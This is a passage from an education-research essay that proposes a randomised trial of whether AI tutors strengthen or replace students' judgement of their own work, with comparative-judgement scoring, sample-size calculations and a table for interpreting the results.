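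Disagreement between teachers limits how accurate any student can appear. If two teachers' marks correlate at 0.64, and their errors are random, each teacher's marks correlate at √0.64 = 0.8 with the average marks of a very large panel. Students who predicted the panel's marks perfectly would therefore correlate at only 0.8 with one teacher. Correcting for this much disagreement would raise the average correlation between students' and experts' marks from about 0.44 to 0.44 ÷ 0.8 = 0.55.

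Comparative judgement is a better standard for work of this sort. A judge sees two essays and decides which is better, without giving either a mark. Several judges do this for many pairs, and a statistical model uses their decisions to place all the essays on one scale. In the most common model, a judge will prefer essay A to essay B about 73% of the time if A is one unit higher on the scale, and about 88% of the time if A is two units higher. The probability that a judge prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)), where *a* and *b* are the essays' positions on the scale.

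Comparing pairs of essays is easier than marking them, and it doesn't matter whether a judge is harsh or generous, because every judge has to choose one essay from each pair. Several judges see each essay, so one person's odd preference has less influence.

The method has weaknesses. If every judge is impressed by length, longer essays will rank higher, just as they would with ordinary marks. The scale also shows only which essays are better, so someone still has to decide where a pass begins. Judges would also need nearly 90 hours to compare 1,050 paragraphs, if each paragraph appeared in ten comparisons and each of the 5,250 choices took a minute.

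Students can use the same method to assess themselves. Suppose a student compares their own essay with ten anonymous essays that experts have placed on the scale, and thinks it is better than seven of them. If the experts place it above only four, the student has overrated it by three places. Both the student and the experts are comparing essays, so neither has to interpret a mark out of 100.

The judges should be people who do not know which group a student was in. An AI judge might favor the sort of writing that an AI tutor encourages, and students who had learned the same preferences would then seem to judge their own work well.

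### A proposed trial

The following trial is a proposal that nobody has yet run. First-year students take an eight-week course in reading research. In each weekly session, they read short descriptions of studies, decide whether a claim follows from each, and write a paragraph criticising one study. Researchers randomly assign them to three groups that spend the same time on the same tasks:

- **No AI.** Students check their answers against a key, reread their paragraph and revise it.
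- **AI at once.** A tutor comments as soon as a student finishes an answer or paragraph, and the student revises.
- **Self-assessment first, with fading.** Students say how sure they are of each answer and name the weakest point of their paragraph before the tutor comments. The tutor doesn't see what they wrote until it has given its own view, so it cannot simply agree with them.

In the third group, the tutor comments fully for the first two weeks. In weeks 3 and 4, it says only whether the student has missed something important, and if so, the student has to find it. It comments on half of the work in weeks 5 and 6 and a quarter in the last two weeks, while students continue to assess all of their work. The researchers also check the tutor's logs, as described for *MetaCLASS*, to see whether it waited for students to judge their own work first.

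Four weeks after the course, everyone takes a supervised test without AI. Over two days, students answer 100 new questions about whether a claim follows from a study and rate their confidence in each answer. Another ten questions come from a subject the course did not cover. Students also write two new paragraphs and compare each with ten others that experts have placed on a scale. None of these ratings counts towards a grade, because students who can gain marks by overrating themselves tend to do so.

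At the end, each student picks ten of their 100 answers for a teacher to check. This shows whether students can act on their doubts as well as report them. A student who got 30 wrong would find about three mistakes by picking at random, so three is the baseline for that student.

The main comparison is between the two AI groups, and the main outcome is discrimination. The researchers register both in advance, along with the other measures, so they cannot later choose whichever result looks best.

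The trial needs about 175 students in each of its three groups, or 525 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups at the usual 0.05 threshold. The approximate formula for the size of each group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3². Dai's study had about 30 students in each of four groups, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

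Schools often have to give everyone in a class the same tool. Classmates tend to have similar results because they share a teacher and influence one another, so each extra student from the same class adds less information. If classes have 25 students and the intraclass correlation is 0.05 (meaning that differences between classes account for 5% of the variation in results), researchers have to multiply the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, which brings each group to about 385 students, or 16 classes.

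These numbers are minimums because some students will miss the final test and a noisy measure makes a real difference harder to detect. Judging by the reliability Rahnev found, if the groups' true discrimination differed by 0.3 standard deviations, the trial would need about 200 students per group with 100 questions, but over 400 with only 50. Testing all three pairs of groups, with a correction for the extra comparisons, would raise the basic figure from 175 to about 235 students per group.

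A trial this large would probably require several universities. Meyer and colleagues describe a workshop where researchers called for an even larger international trial of feedback, with many sites and several groups, to find out where and for whom feedback works. That trial could include students' judgement as an outcome.

The third group differs from the second in both self-assessment and fading, so if it does better, the trial cannot show which was responsible. A fourth group that assessed itself first but always got full comments would separate their effects. A fifth group that assessed itself without any AI would show whether the tutor was needed. If money is limited, it seems sensible to find out first whether the combination works.

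### Which results would count

The table shows how to interpret the main possibilities for either AI group. Each compares that group with the students who had no AI.

| Result on the later test, without AI | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Better discrimination and more accurate placing of their own paragraphs, with scores at least as high | The tutor strengthened judgement |
| Higher scores, but no clear difference in discrimination or placing | The tutor taught the subject, with no sign that it improved judgement |
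| Smaller bias, but the same expected scores | Students learned more; this says nothing about judgement |
| Higher confidence, but no better discrimination or placing | The tutor made students surer of themselves |
| Worse discrimination or placing, although their work was better while they had the AI | The tutor replaced judgement |

The first result would be most convincing if metacognitive efficiency also rose. If discrimination rose only as much as the students' higher scores would predict, the tutor would have helped them find their mistakes by teaching them more about research. That would still be good, but an ordinary lesson might do the same.

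In the last row, the better work done with AI matters because it distinguishes a tutor that replaces students' judgment from one that teaches badly. A confusing tutor could make students worse at everything. If students write better paragraphs with the tutor but later judge their own paragraphs less accurately than students who never had it, the most likely explanation is that the tutor had been judging their work for them.

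Finding no significant difference would not show that a tutor is harmless. With 175 students in each group, the margin of error is about 0.2 standard deviations either way, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with a small loss. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss would worry them and recruit enough students to rule it out.

Interpreting the comparison between the two AI groups also requires the group without AI. Suppose students who assessed themselves first discriminate better than those who got comments at once, but no better than those who had no AI. Self-assessment and fading would then have prevented the tutor from doing harm, but would not have made students better judges of their own work than checking their answers against a key did.
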